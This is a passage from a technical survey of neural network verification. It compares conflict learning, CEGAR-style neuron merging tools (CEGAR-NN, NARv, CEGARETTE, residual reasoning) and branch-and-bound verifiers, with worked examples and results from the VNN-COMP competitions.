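Davis and Wu added the lemmas to two verifiers that already learned conflicts, Marabou with PICID and α,β-CROWN with BICCOS. The table covers properties that each version proved, and the times and subproblem counts are averages.

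| Verifier, benchmark | Proofs: before, after | Seconds: before, after | Subproblems: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99, 124 | 142.2, 75.6 | 1,724, 795 |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102, 137 | 12.8, 37.7 | 16, 13 |
| Marabou, SafeNLP | 242, 266 | 42.5, 25.9 | 3,983, 2,309 |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Adv | 91, 92 | 5.1, 4.3 | 2,447, 1,583 |
| α,β-CROWN, CNN-A-Mix | 88, 90 | 13.3, 10.1 | 4,434, 2,713 |
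| α,β-CROWN, CNN-B-Adv | 95, 97 | 17.9, 16.1 | 9,096, 2,652 |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131, 135 | 31.0, 30.0 | 1,684, 1,763 |

The gains are much larger for Marabou than for α,β-CROWN. On CNN-B-Adv, α,β-CROWN needed less than a third as many subproblems with the lemmas but saved only a tenth of the time. But on SafeNLP, a set of language-processing networks, Marabou found fewer violations with the lemmas (575) than without them (596). Davis and Wu attribute the drop to a change in the order of the search.

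Some of the improvement may not come from reusing conflicts. Every input puts a neuron in one phase or the other, so the looser of the two bounds from the quick passes holds without any split. On ACAS Xu, this tightened an average of 733 bounds per problem. Davis and Wu count how often each part of the method succeeds, but don't measure each part's effect on time.

The method is also less lazy than BLAST because it computes facts about every unstable neuron before any proof has failed. These computations took 19.2% of the total time on MNIST.

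### Why conflicts close few branches

Clause learning made SAT solvers practical for much larger formulas, but it has helped network verifiers less. One likely reason is that their conflicts tend to be larger. A SAT solver's contradiction follows from particular clauses, which may involve only a few of the assigned variables. A network verifier's bound adds up errors from many neurons, and the proof may succeed only because many splits each remove a little of the total error. Dropping any one of those splits can then undo the proof, as happens in the three-neuron example when C is inactive.

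The direct evidence on clause size comes from Duong and colleagues, whose largest problem had 62,464 neurons and produced learned clauses with 16 choices on average. They point out that such a clause can rule out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations of phases. But this is one in 65,536 of all combinations, and many of the others may be impossible anyway. By comparison, the conflict between B and C rules out one in four. A clause with 16 choices also can't force a phase until 15 of them hold, which may happen only deep in the tree, where little work remains to be saved.

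The SAT checks in Davis and Wu's experiments closed few subproblems too, about 1% of those they examined in Marabou and 2% to 7% in α,β-CROWN. Shortening the conflicts should help. The lemmas shortened more than 90% of the conflicts the method tried to shorten in Marabou, but only 16% to 47% in α,β-CROWN, depending on the benchmark.

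## Merging neurons and splitting them again: the explicit alternative

The verifiers described so far keep the network as it is and approximate what its neurons compute. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, change the network itself. Their method merges neurons until the network is much smaller, verifies the small network, and splits some of the merged neurons again if verification produces a spurious counterexample. This is almost textbook CEGAR, with the smaller network as the abstract system. Later papers call the tool CEGAR-NN. It can use any verifier that returns counterexamples, regardless of how that verifier works.

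The method applies to a network with one output and a property of the form "the output is at most c". It ensures that the smaller network's output is at least as large as the original's on every input in the region, so if the smaller network's output never exceeds c there, the original's doesn't either.

### Sorting neurons by their effect on the output

A merge has to raise the values of some neurons and lower those of others to increase the output, so the method first labels each neuron. A neuron is "inc" if raising its value can only raise the output, and "dec" if lowering its value can only raise the output. Many neurons are neither, because raising their value increases the output through some connections and decreases it through others.

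The method replaces such a neuron with copies that each keep all its incoming weights, and so compute the same value, and divides its outgoing connections among them. It first separates the positive outgoing weights from the negative ones. Then, working backward from the output, it splits each copy again by whether its connections lead to inc or dec neurons. A copy is inc if it has positive weights into inc neurons or negative weights into dec neurons, and dec otherwise. A neuron ends up with at most four copies, and the enlarged network computes the same function as the original.

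The earlier network for the largest of three inputs, for example, has neurons for x, w and y − x in its first layer, and for m and w − m in its second. Both second-layer neurons are inc. The neuron for y − x adds to m but subtracts from w − m, so it is split into an inc copy that feeds m and a dec copy that feeds w − m. The neuron for x is split for the same reason, so the network grows from five hidden neurons to seven.

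### The merge rule

Two neurons in the same layer can merge if they have the same label and their outgoing weights have the same sign. For two inc neurons, the merged neuron has these weights:

- on each incoming connection, the larger of the two original weights;
- on each outgoing connection, the sum of the two original weights.

For two dec neurons, the smaller incoming weight replaces the larger one.

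Together, these two rules ensure that merging never lowers the output. If the incoming values are not negative, taking the larger weight on every connection makes the merged neuron's value at least as large as either original value. Adding the outgoing weights then has the same effect as keeping both neurons and raising each to the merged value. Both are inc, so this can't lower the output. For dec neurons, the merged value is no larger than either original value, which again can't lower the output.

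The condition that incoming values be nonnegative always holds after the first hidden layer, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. A network's inputs can be negative, but a verifier can meet the condition there by measuring each input from the lower end of its range and adjusting the constants.

Merging works best on neurons that nearly duplicate each other. Suppose a network computes

½·ReLU(y − x) + ½·ReLU(y − 0.9x)

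with x and y between 0 and 1. The merged network is ReLU(y − 0.9x), which is never more than 0.05 too high, and the verifier has one phase to settle instead of two. Identical neurons merge with no error at all.

The method can keep adding neurons to a merged neuron, so each layer becomes a set of groups. When no more neurons can be merged, a layer has at most four, one for each combination of labels, however many it had at first.

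### Separating a neuron

If a counterexample from the merged network is spurious, CEGAR-NN uses it to choose one original neuron to remove from its group.

To choose which neuron to split from its group, the method compares each neuron with the merged neuron that replaces it. The neuron's score is the difference between their values at the counterexample, multiplied by the largest difference between their corresponding incoming weights. The neuron with the highest score leaves its group.

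Elboher and colleagues give an example with three merged neurons and two inputs. Their incoming weights are (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), so the merged neuron has weights (4, −1). At the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the three neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, while the merged neuron has value 4. The first neuron's value differs from the merged neuron's by 3 and its weights differ by up to 3, so its score is their product, 9. The second scores 0 because its value matches, and the third scores 4. CEGAR-NN therefore separates the first neuron and leaves the other two merged.

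This score measures the error in a neuron's value but not the neuron's influence on the output, because it leaves out the outgoing weights. A neuron with a large error and a tiny outgoing weight could rank first, much as a phase split can remove a large gap that hardly affects the bound.

One separation may not remove the counterexample, whereas a refinement in Clarke and colleagues' version of CEGAR does. Each separation lowers the merged network's output or leaves it unchanged, and never takes it below the original network's, but the output at the counterexample may still be above c.

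The loop must end because each separation adds a neuron and only finitely many can be restored. But if it runs to the end, the last network is the enlarged one, with up to four copies of every original neuron. Copies of the same neuron always have the same phase, but a verifier that doesn't account for this may split on each of them.

### Merging the two neurons of max(x, y)

The two-neuron network for max(x, y) needs no copies, because both neurons feed into the output with weight 1. The neuron for x has incoming weights 1 and 0, and the neuron for y − x has −1 and 1. The larger weights are 1 and 1, and the outgoing weights add up to 2, so the merged network is

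2·ReLU(x + y)

On the unit square this reaches 4 at x = y = 1. The true maximum is 1, the triangle relaxation gives 1.5, and even plain interval arithmetic gives 2. The merge is this loose because it keeps the larger weight on x, which is 1, and discards the −1 that makes the second neuron's output shrink as x grows.

The example also shows why incoming values must not be negative. At x = −1 and y = 0, the original network outputs 1 but the merged one outputs 0.

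Suppose the property is that the output is at most 1 and the verifier returns the counterexample x = y = 1. The original network outputs 1 there, so the counterexample is spurious. The neuron for x has the value 1, while the merged neuron has the value 2, and their weights differ by at most 1, so the neuron for x scores 1. The neuron for y − x has the value 0 and a weight that differs by 2, so it scores 4. CEGAR-NN therefore separates the neuron for y − x, although separating either neuron would restore the original network because the group has only two. The verifier then has to prove the property for the original network, which takes a phase split on y − x, so the query on the merged network was wasted.

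This toy network doesn't show the strengths of either method. It has no redundant neurons for merging to remove and only one way to group its neurons, whereas a layer of 50 neurons allows many stages between fully merged and fully separate. It also has only one unstable neuron, so a branching heuristic has no choice to make.

### How this differs from a phase split

A phase split on y − x replaces one problem with two. Each covers half of the square and fixes the phase of that neuron, while the network's weights stay the same. Separating y − x from its group instead produces a single new problem that still covers the whole square. This changes the network's weights and adds a neuron, but does not fix any neuron's phase.

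Phase splits can double the number of subproblems at every level, while each separation of merged neurons in CEGAR-NN adds at most one query, on a slightly larger network. CEGAR-NN doesn't avoid the exponential running time of exact verification, because each query in its refinement loop goes to a complete verifier such as Marabou, which has to split on the phases of the merged network's ReLU neurons.

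CEGAR-NN also can't keep a neuron merged for some inputs and separate for others. By contrast, in the phase-splitting proof for the largest of three inputs, the last neuron could stay relaxed in one leaf while the other two leaves fixed its phase. After each refinement, CEGAR-NN's verifier starts again on the whole input region, including parts where the previous network was already safe. BLAST's designers introduced lazy abstraction to avoid refining everywhere and rechecking safe parts, so CEGAR-NN resembles the earlier, basic CEGAR loop. Unlike BaBSR and FSB, however, CEGAR-NN uses the spurious counterexample to choose its refinement.

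Li and colleagues call the merging approach "structural" abstraction refinement because it simplifies the network's topology. They contrast it with "dataflow" refinement, their term for methods like DRG-BaB that approximate the values passing through an unchanged network.

### The ACAS Xu experiments

Elboher and colleagues tested CEGAR-NN on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with Marabou as the verifier and a limit of 20 hours per query. Each network has 310 neurons, 300 of them hidden. Sorting can expand the hidden neurons to 1,200, and full merging reduces them to at most 24.

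They first compared two ways to start. One merges neurons as far as possible. The other samples some inputs from the region beforehand and stops merging as soon as one of them violates the property on the merged network. At each step, it merges the pair of neurons whose incoming weights are closest. In the example with three neurons, the largest weight differences are 3 for the first and second, 1 for the first and third, and 2 for the second and third, so it would merge the first and third.

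They expected the cautious start to be faster because it should need fewer refinements, but full merging was almost always faster. They suggest this may be because a network with a few neurons per layer is so easy to verify that extra rounds take little time. ReluVal's usual advantage over DCut had a similar cause. Another possible reason is that the cautious algorithm, as printed, keeps the merge that caused the sampled input to fail. Its first query then usually fails too, so starting cautiously doesn't save that round.

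The runs that started from full merging and finished ended with a network of 268.8 neurons on average, 13% fewer than the original 310. Most proofs therefore needed a network not much smaller than the original.

The main experiment compared CEGAR-NN, starting from full merging, with Marabou alone on two properties for each of the 45 networks. Another 900 queries tested robustness. The table gives median times for the queries that both tools solved, counting only the time spent on verification queries.

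| Queries | Tool | Solved | Median seconds | Average neurons in last network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ACAS Xu properties | Marabou alone | 35 | 63,671 | 310 |
| 90 ACAS Xu properties | CEGAR-NN | 58 | 1,045 | 385 |
| 900 robustness queries | Marabou alone | 893 | 15.07 | 310 |
| 900 robustness queries | CEGAR-NN | 805 | 0.026 | 104.4 |

On the 90 properties, CEGAR-NN solved 23 more queries and reduced the median time from nearly 18 hours to about 17 minutes. Its final networks were larger than the originals, but Elboher and colleagues suggest that they were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged. The number of neurons is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, especially when some neurons are copies.

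On the robustness queries, CEGAR-NN was hundreds of times faster than Marabou alone in the typical case and used a third as many neurons, but it failed to finish 88 queries that Marabou alone solved. The proof is almost immediate when full merging is accurate enough. Otherwise, the loop can take longer to work through a series of merged networks than Marabou would have taken on the original.

The choice of robustness queries favored merging. Elboher and colleagues picked inputs where the network's chosen advice scored much better than the second-best, and checked only whether those two could change places. Such a property has a lot of slack, so a proof can tolerate a large error.

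### NARv: freezing neurons as well as merging them

The larger weights that merging produces cause error even if the neuron varies little over the region. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) adds another way to remove a neuron, called freezing. Its tool, NARv, replaces an inc neuron with its upper bound or a dec neuron with its lower bound. The neuron is then a constant, so NARv adds its contribution to the constants of the next layer and deletes the neuron.

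In the max(x, y) network, freezing the neuron for y − x at its upper bound of 1 leaves x + 1, which is at most 2, whereas merging gave a bound of 4. ReluVal's relaxation of this neuron gives the same upper bound as freezing. Freezing therefore adds ordinary neuron bounds, and through them the input region, to a method that had used only the weights. NARv computes these bounds once, on the original network, using ReluVal.

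NARv also reduces the maximum number of copies per neuron from four to two when the incoming values are not negative. In that case, the merge rule works for any two inc neurons, whatever the signs of their outgoing weights, so the sign label is unnecessary.

NARv builds its first network by repeatedly picking the neuron whose bounds have the lowest midpoint, on the assumption that this neuron matters least, and estimating whether merging or freezing it would lose less accuracy. It stops when a sampled input violates the property, as the cautious version of CEGAR-NN does.

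#### Undoing steps in a safe order

Refinement undoes some of these steps, but Liu and colleagues found that the grouping of neurons doesn't fully determine the merged network, because merges in adjacent layers affect each other's weights.

In the network that computes the largest of three inputs, for example, merging all neurons with matching labels in the first layer and then in the second gives 4(x + y + w), while merging the second layer first gives 6(x + y + w). With x and w up to 1 and y up to 2, these reach 16 and 24, while the real maximum is 2. Both orders produce the same groups and valid over-approximations, but merging the second layer first takes the larger weight on each connection before adding the weights, which never gives a tighter bound than adding first.

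Undoing merges in an arbitrary order can therefore produce a network that is no longer an over-approximation. NARv records which steps depend on which others and undoes a step only when nothing still depends on it. Among the permitted steps, it picks the one with the largest error at the spurious counterexample. For a frozen neuron, this error is the difference between the constant and the neuron's actual value there. NARv repeats this until the counterexample disappears, a guarantee that CEGAR-NN's single separations lack. However, NARv may have to undo other steps before it can restore the neuron with the largest error.

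#### Results

Liu and colleagues compared NARv with both versions of CEGAR-NN on 900 ACAS Xu robustness problems for each of four perturbation sizes ε, with a limit of one hour per problem. All three tools used Marabou. Each entry gives the number of problems solved, the average time in seconds and the average number of hidden neurons in the final network.

| ε | NARv | CEGAR-NN, cautious start | CEGAR-NN, full merging |
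|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888; 50; 271 | 892; 629; 860 | 884; 1,373; 828 |
| 0.02 | 881; 88; 210 | 815; 1,185; 882 | 731; 1,980; 824 |
| 0.03 | 893; 105; 212 | 497; 2,331; 887 | 368; 2,836; 784 |
| 0.04 | 886; 169; 229 | 327; 2,742; 884 | 233; 3,035; 684 |

The paper's headline speedup for NARv comes entirely from the results at ε = 0.01, where NARv was 11.6 times faster than CEGAR-NN with the cautious start and 26.6 times faster than CEGAR-NN with full merging. At larger perturbations, the difference in solved problems is more informative. At ε = 0.04, NARv solved 886 problems and the better version of CEGAR-NN solved 327.

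NARv finished with fewer hidden neurons than the original 300, but CEGAR-NN finished with more than twice as many. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the initial copying, which leaves CEGAR-NN with up to 1,200 neurons to reduce. They didn't test freezing and the smaller number of copies separately, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

The results also contradict the earlier finding about how to start, since the cautious version of CEGAR-NN solved more problems than full merging at every ε and was faster on average. The time limit was shorter, and the problems were probably harder because Liu and colleagues required the network's advice to stay the same but did not choose inputs where that advice was far ahead of the second-best. With a smaller margin, full merging would need many more refinements before a proof succeeds. Which start is better may therefore depend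 on how much error the property can tolerate.

On larger networks, they compared NARv with the verifiers it calls. The MNIST network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and the CIFAR-10 network has six of 100 neurons each. Each run was limited to ten hours, and runs that reached the limit count as ten hours in the averages.

| Network, ε | Problems | Marabou alone: solved, seconds | NARv with Marabou: solved, seconds |
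|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | 25 | 25; 60 | 25; 100 |
| MNIST, 0.03 | 25 | 22; 7,085 | 25; 972 |
| MNIST, 0.04 | 25 | 15; 17,063 | 25; 2,458 |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 25 | 7; 28,465 | 20; 8,057 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 12 | 12; 8,824 | 12; 1,582 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.002 | 12 | 4; 28,516 | 8; 12,545 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.003 | 12 | 0; 36,000 | 7; 15,242 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.004 | 12 | 0; 36,000 | 7; 15,201 |

Merging and freezing helped in every row except the easiest. NARv also sped up Planet, which solved 21 of the 48 CIFAR-10 problems with it and one without it. But the choice of verifier mattered as much as the abstraction. On the MNIST network with ε = 0.05, Planet alone solved all 25 problems in an average of 1,276 seconds, while NARv with Marabou solved 20 in an average of 8,057 seconds.

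#### Later ways to merge

*Abstraction and Refinement* measures the importance of a neuron by the midpoint of its bounds. *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (2025) describes ARVerifier, a tool that instead merges similar neurons. The tool compares neurons by their output ranges, their values at particular inputs, their weights and their depth in the network. It uses sample inputs found by adversarial attacks to determine when to stop merging, whereas the earlier tools used random ones.

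The reported savings are fairly small. On ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, ARVerifier reduced verification time by up to 11.61% with α,β-CROWN, 18.70% with VeriNet and 12.20% with Marabou. The paper also reports improvements of 26.64% and 46.87% over NARv and CEGAR-NN, but which figure belongs to which tool differs between its abstract and introduction.

The CORA toolbox has another kind of merging, which combines neurons with similar bounds and adds an interval to the next layer's biases to cover the difference. The merged network outputs a set that contains the original output, so merging does not have to change the output in only one direction. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this kind of merging to produce proofs.

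### CEGARETTE: raising the threshold

If merging raises the output everywhere by at least d, the merged network can exceed the threshold by up to d without any violation in the original. Cohen and colleagues use this idea in CEGARETTE, an extension of CEGAR-NN that changes the property along with the network.

In their example, one input between 20 and 21 feeds two neurons with weights 10 and 1, whose outgoing weights are 3 and 4. The property requires an output of at most 800. The original network outputs between 680 and 714, so the property holds. Merging the two neurons gives one with an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 7, and the merged network outputs between 1,400 and 1,470. CEGAR-NN would find a spurious counterexample and restore the original network.

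CEGARETTE computes a lower bound of 1,400 on the merged network's output and an upper bound of 714 on the original's, so the merge has added at least 686 on every input. CEGARETTE raises the threshold by this amount, d, from 800 to 1,486, and the merged network now satisfies the property. In general, d is the merged network's lower bound minus the original's upper bound, or zero if that is negative. CEGARETTE recomputes d after each refinement.

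This cannot help with max(x, y) on the unit square, where d is zero because the merged output starts at 0 and the original reaches 1.

A short calculation suggests that the rule is weaker than it looks. Let L be the lower bound on the merged output and U the upper bound on the original output, and suppose L is larger than U, so that the threshold rises to c + L − U. There are two cases:

- If U is at most c, then U alone already proves the property for the original network.
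- If U is greater than c, the new threshold is below L. Every input in the region still violates the merged query, so raising the threshold has removed no counterexample.

The rule as printed can therefore help only when bound propagation on the original network has already proved the property. In the example, the bound of 714 proves that the output is at most 800, so no merging is necessary.

The experiments are consistent with this. On ACAS Xu, Cohen and colleagues tried three ways to compute the bounds. With plain intervals, CEGARETTE finished 397 queries, as many as CEGAR-NN. It finished 851 with symbolic bounds and 833 with DeepPoly. Better bounds on the original network would be enough to explain the increase.

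They then compared CEGARETTE, using symbolic bounds, with CEGAR-NN on these queries and on three MNIST networks with 144 to 320 hidden neurons. The time limit was two hours for ACAS Xu and three days for MNIST. The last two columns cover only queries that both tools finished.

| Network | Finished: CEGAR-NN, CEGARETTE | Faster: CEGAR-NN, CEGARETTE | Fewer refinements: CEGAR-NN, CEGARETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
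| ACAS Xu | 397, 851 | 272, 115 | 73, 2 |
| MNIST-1 | 396, 576 | 127, 252 | 1, 283 |
| MNIST-2 | 230, 718 | 83, 134 | 0, 133 |
| MNIST-3 | 595, 529 | 195, 263 | 6, 51 |
| Total | 1,618, 2,674 | 677, 764 | 80, 469 |

CEGARETTE finished 65% more queries overall than CEGAR-NN. Cohen and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the changed property, since the two tools share their verifier and their merge and refine steps. But CEGAR-NN also lacks CEGARETTE's check on the original network's bounds, so the right comparison would be with a version of CEGAR-NN that has it. CEGARETTE was usually slower on the ACAS Xu queries that both tools finished, and it finished fewer queries on MNIST-3.

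### Residual reasoning: keeping facts between networks

CEGAR-NN discards everything the verifier proved about one merged network before it starts on the next. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) keeps some of these facts as clauses about neuron phases, much as a verifier keeps learned conflicts when the network stays the same.

Suppose the verifier splits on a merged inc neuron and proves that no violation exists when that neuron is active. It finds a violation with the neuron inactive, but this violation is spurious, so refinement separates the neuron into two. The method then adds a clause for the new network requiring at least one of the two neurons to be inactive.

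To see why this is sound, suppose some input violated the property in the refined network with both neurons active. The merged neuron's pre-activation is at least as large as either neuron's, so the merged neuron would also be active on this input. The merged network's output is at least as large as the refined network's, so the merged network would violate the property too. But the verifier has already ruled out a violation with the merged neuron active.

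This argument works even if only one of the two neurons is active, so the verifier could record a stronger fact under the same conditions, that both neurons must be inactive. For a dec neuron the phases are reversed: if the merged neuron can't be inactive in a violation, then neither of the two neurons that replace it can be inactive.

A clause applies only in branches where the verifier has made the same choices in both searches for the other neurons in that layer and the layers before it. In all later layers, it must also have fixed every inc neuron as active and every dec neuron as inactive. A verifier that splits early layers first would meet this second condition only deep in the tree, where a clause can save little work. The max(x, y) example has no clause to keep. Its merged neuron is always active, because x + y is never negative on the unit square, and the spurious counterexample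 lies in that active branch.

Elboher and colleagues built the method into Marabou and compared it with CEGAR-NN on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries (180 about safety properties and 900 about robustness), with a two-hour limit. Timeouts fell from 125 to 102. Not counting differences of less than five seconds, the new version was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119. It visited an average of 5.6 states of the search tree, 21.5% fewer than CEGAR-NN's 7.2.

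Managing the clauses took 82 of the average 885 seconds, which offset part of that saving. Unlike with CEGAR-NN, a user can't switch to another verifier without modifying it, because the verifier has to record its splits and check the conditions on each clause.

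## Why splitting displaced merging in practice

Every merging tool described so far passes its smaller networks to a verifier that splits on phases. Merging was therefore an extra loop around a splitting verifier, not a replacement for splitting, and developers have mostly left that loop out.

### The competition record

The clearest evidence comes from VNN-COMP, a verification competition held every year since 2020. Since 2021 the organizers have run all the tools themselves, on rented machines of roughly equal cost and with a time limit for each problem. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the top two tools in 2021 and the top three in 2022 used branch and bound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025)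 observes that the best tools were converging on branch and bound with bound propagation on a GPU. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern a year later.

The table covers five of the six editions since 2021.

| Edition | Entrants | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | ERAN or OVAL, depending on the scoring |
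| 2022 | 11 | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | VeriNet |
| 2024 | 8 | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | Marabou |
| 2025 | 7 | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
| 2026 | 13 | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |

PyRAT splits input ranges on small networks and ReLUs on large ones. Vibecheck, a newcomer from Stony Brook University, combines several relaxations with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU.

None of the tool descriptions from 2025 or 2026 mentions merging neurons. The teams write these short descriptions themselves, so they may have left out a minor use of merging. But two groups with their own merging methods entered verifiers that apparently didn't use them. Guy Katz, who helped to develop CEGAR-NN, was on the Marabou team in 2024. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes that entry as using convex optimization, abstract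 interpretation and a parallel splitting algorithm. The CORA toolbox, which came fourth in 2025 and sixth in 2026, can also merge neurons, but its team describes both entries as splitting inputs and neurons and narrowing the input region.

The competition's scoring disadvantages merging tools. Every benchmark counts equally, so a tool does well by supporting many kinds of network. The number of benchmarks grew from 5 in 2020 to 30 in 2026. Of the 24 in the 2026 main track, only six used plain fully connected ReLU networks, the kind on which researchers tested CEGAR-NN and NARv. A tool limited to those six could have scored at most 600 of the 2,400 points, enough for eleventh place.

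The 2026 competition also used larger networks and shorter time limits than the merging experiments. NARv's largest networks had 600 hidden neurons, and its runs on them could last ten hours. One competition benchmark of fully connected image classifiers used seven layers of 250 neurons and allowed about 30 seconds per problem. The CIFAR-100 networks had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and a limit of 100 seconds, and the largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters. On ACAS Xu, the main benchmark shared with the merging experiments, the competition allowed 116 seconds per problem, while CEGAR-NN's median time was 1,045 seconds on older hardware.

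So splitting clearly did displace merging, but the rankings alone can't explain why.

### What one query costs

A merged network is still a ReLU network, so verifying it is NP-complete in general, whereas bounding a relaxation takes polynomial time. But merging needs far fewer queries. For an ACAS Xu network, CEGAR-NN starts with at most 24 hidden neurons and can grow to at most 1,200, so it needs at most 1,177 queries. Branch and bound on N unstable neurons can produce 2ᴺ leaves.

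These worst cases don't favor splitting. Suppose each extra neuron doubles the time for an exact query. Then all the earlier queries together take less time than the last one, because

2²⁴ + 2²⁵ + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ < 2ᵏ

The refinement loop would then take at most twice as long as verifying the final network alone. If that network were even slightly smaller than the original, merging would save a great deal of time.

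In practice, verification time usually grows much more slowly than this, because a good verifier settles most phases without splitting. The earlier queries then make up a larger share of the total time. If each extra neuron added only 1% to the time, a loop of 100 queries would take about 64 times as long as its last query alone. This may partly explain why CEGAR-NN solved fewer of the robustness queries than Marabou did alone.

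A splitting verifier can make many queries only if each one is quick. The clearest evidence is the CORA experiment, where exact input ranges from linear programs took about 800 times as long as approximate ones, with almost the same number of subproblems. β-CROWN handled roughly 2,300 branches per second on the Base network, while the older linear-program verifier needed about 2.3 seconds per branch.

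But a slower query can reduce the total time if it makes enough other queries unnecessary. The relaxation tighter than the triangle made each subproblem slower to bound but more than halved the total time, and MN-BaB came second in 2022 with constraints on groups of neurons. Merging would also have to save more time than it adds, so its value depends on how much a merged query achieves beyond what a relaxation already provides.

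### A relaxed neuron is already abstracted

Merging lets a verifier avoid detailed work on neurons that make little difference to the property. A relaxation can do this too. Take the two-neuron network for max(x, y) and add ten neurons with very small weights:

output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) + 0.01·(ReLU(v₁) + … + ReLU(v₁₀))

The inputs x and y range over [0, 1], and each v ranges over [−1, 1]. The property is that the output is at most 1.2, which is true because the ten small neurons add at most 0.1 in total.

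Eleven neurons are unstable here, so a method that treats every neuron exactly must consider 2,048 combinations of phases. If we first replace the ten small neurons with the constant 0.1, only two combinations remain.

A branch-and-bound verifier needs only two leaves. It splits on y − x and leaves the ten small neurons relaxed in both halves, where the output bound is 1.1. Removing the small neurons would make each bound slightly faster to compute but wouldn't reduce the number of splits.

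This overlap seems to be the main reason merging adds little to a modern verifier. Branch and bound starts with every unstable neuron abstracted and makes only some of them exact, so it already avoids most of the work merging was meant to avoid. The argument applies less well to the early experiments, where merging helped Marabou considerably even though Marabou also delays splitting until it seems necessary. Merging may have helped because Marabou's linear programs took longer to solve with more neurons.

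Relaxations alone wouldn't have been enough either. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in 2026, searches for a violation and then tries bound propagation with adjustable slopes, without splitting. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which uses the same bounding library, proved 1,982. The gap overstates the value of splitting, since α,β-CROWN also used cutting planes and a GPU and entered more benchmarks. Several benchmark designers had also widened the gap by removing problems that simple bound propagation could solve.

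### How much precision merging loses

CEGAR-NN's merge rule ignores the input region, and its bound on max(x, y) was much looser than the triangle relaxation's.

But merging can also be the more precise method. For the near-duplicate neurons in

½·ReLU(y − x) + ½·ReLU(y − 0.9x)

the real output at x = y = 1 is 0.05. The merged network, ReLU(y − 0.9x), outputs 0.1 there, while the two triangles allow 0.51. The advantage disappears if the verifier then relaxes the merged neuron, because its triangle allows 0.53. It has to split that neuron to benefit from the merge, though one split is enough to make the merged network exact.

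CORA's merging does use the input region. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* sets out the rule in detail:

1. Compute an interval for the output of every neuron in a layer.
2. Choose a group of neurons with similar intervals and delete them.
3. Multiply their intervals by their outgoing weights and add up the results for each neuron in the next layer.
4. Add each total to that neuron's constant, which becomes an interval.

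In the paper's example, three of five hidden neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −5. Deleting them adds the interval [−0.55, −0.45] to the output neuron's constant.

The rule resembles NARv's freezing but keeps both ends of each interval, so it works in both directions at once and doesn't need the copying step that can quadruple the size of CEGAR-NN's networks. It also works for other activation functions, which would suit the competition better.

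With the same neuron bounds, however, deleting a neuron in this way is never more precise than the triangle relaxation. For an unstable neuron with upper bound u, the interval allows any output from 0 to u, and the triangle lies inside that range. For an always-active neuron, the relaxation is exact, while the interval drops the link between the neuron's output and the network's inputs. On max(x, y), deleting the neuron for y − x gives a bound of 2, the same as freezing it. A verifier that already relaxes its neurons can gain speed from this kind of merging, but not precision.

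The experiments suggest that precision matters, though they don't isolate its effect. NARv, which uses neuron bounds, solved far more problems than CEGAR-NN at large perturbations, but it also makes fewer copies of each neuron.

### Whether local refinement matters

In principle, having to verify the whole region again after each refinement should be a serious disadvantage for CEGAR-NN.

The evidence that local refinement explains splitting's advantage is weak. Link's star-set method was fastest when it refined each neuron for the rest of the search instead of only locally. The closest test for merging itself is residual reasoning, which carries some facts from one merged network to the next. It reduced timeouts by only about a fifth, and we might expect a larger improvement if repeated work were CEGAR-NN's main problem. However, residual reasoning can reuse a fact only under strict conditions,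 so it recovers just part of what a fully local method would save.

Marking neurons for exact treatment over the whole region has scaled only to fairly small networks. This is the best evidence for local refinement, though Liao and colleagues also attribute the limited scaling to the method's sequential rounds.

### Batches on a GPU

Phase splits leave the network's weights unchanged. Subproblems differ only in their neuron bounds, slopes and multipliers, so a verifier can bound many of them together. Bound propagation multiplies a row of coefficients by the weights of each layer. For a thousand subproblems, the verifier stacks a thousand rows and multiplies them by each layer's weights in one operation, which a GPU does efficiently.

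A merging loop handles one network at a time, because the counterexample from one query determines the next network. But the verifier inside the loop can still process its subproblems in batches on a GPU, since they all share the current merged network.

Merging neurons is less attractive for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and GPUs have fast routines for this. A neuron merged from several positions has its own weights and takes input from a larger area of the image. The verifier may then have to store the layer as a general matrix, which can take much more memory even though the layer has fewer neurons.

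The measured speed-ups are large but hard to attribute to the GPU. β-CROWN's rate on the Base network was about 5,000 times that of the linear-program verifier, but the bounding method changed along with the hardware. CORA also replaced linear programs with a simpler calculation of approximate input ranges. Neither comparison uses the same algorithm with and without a GPU.

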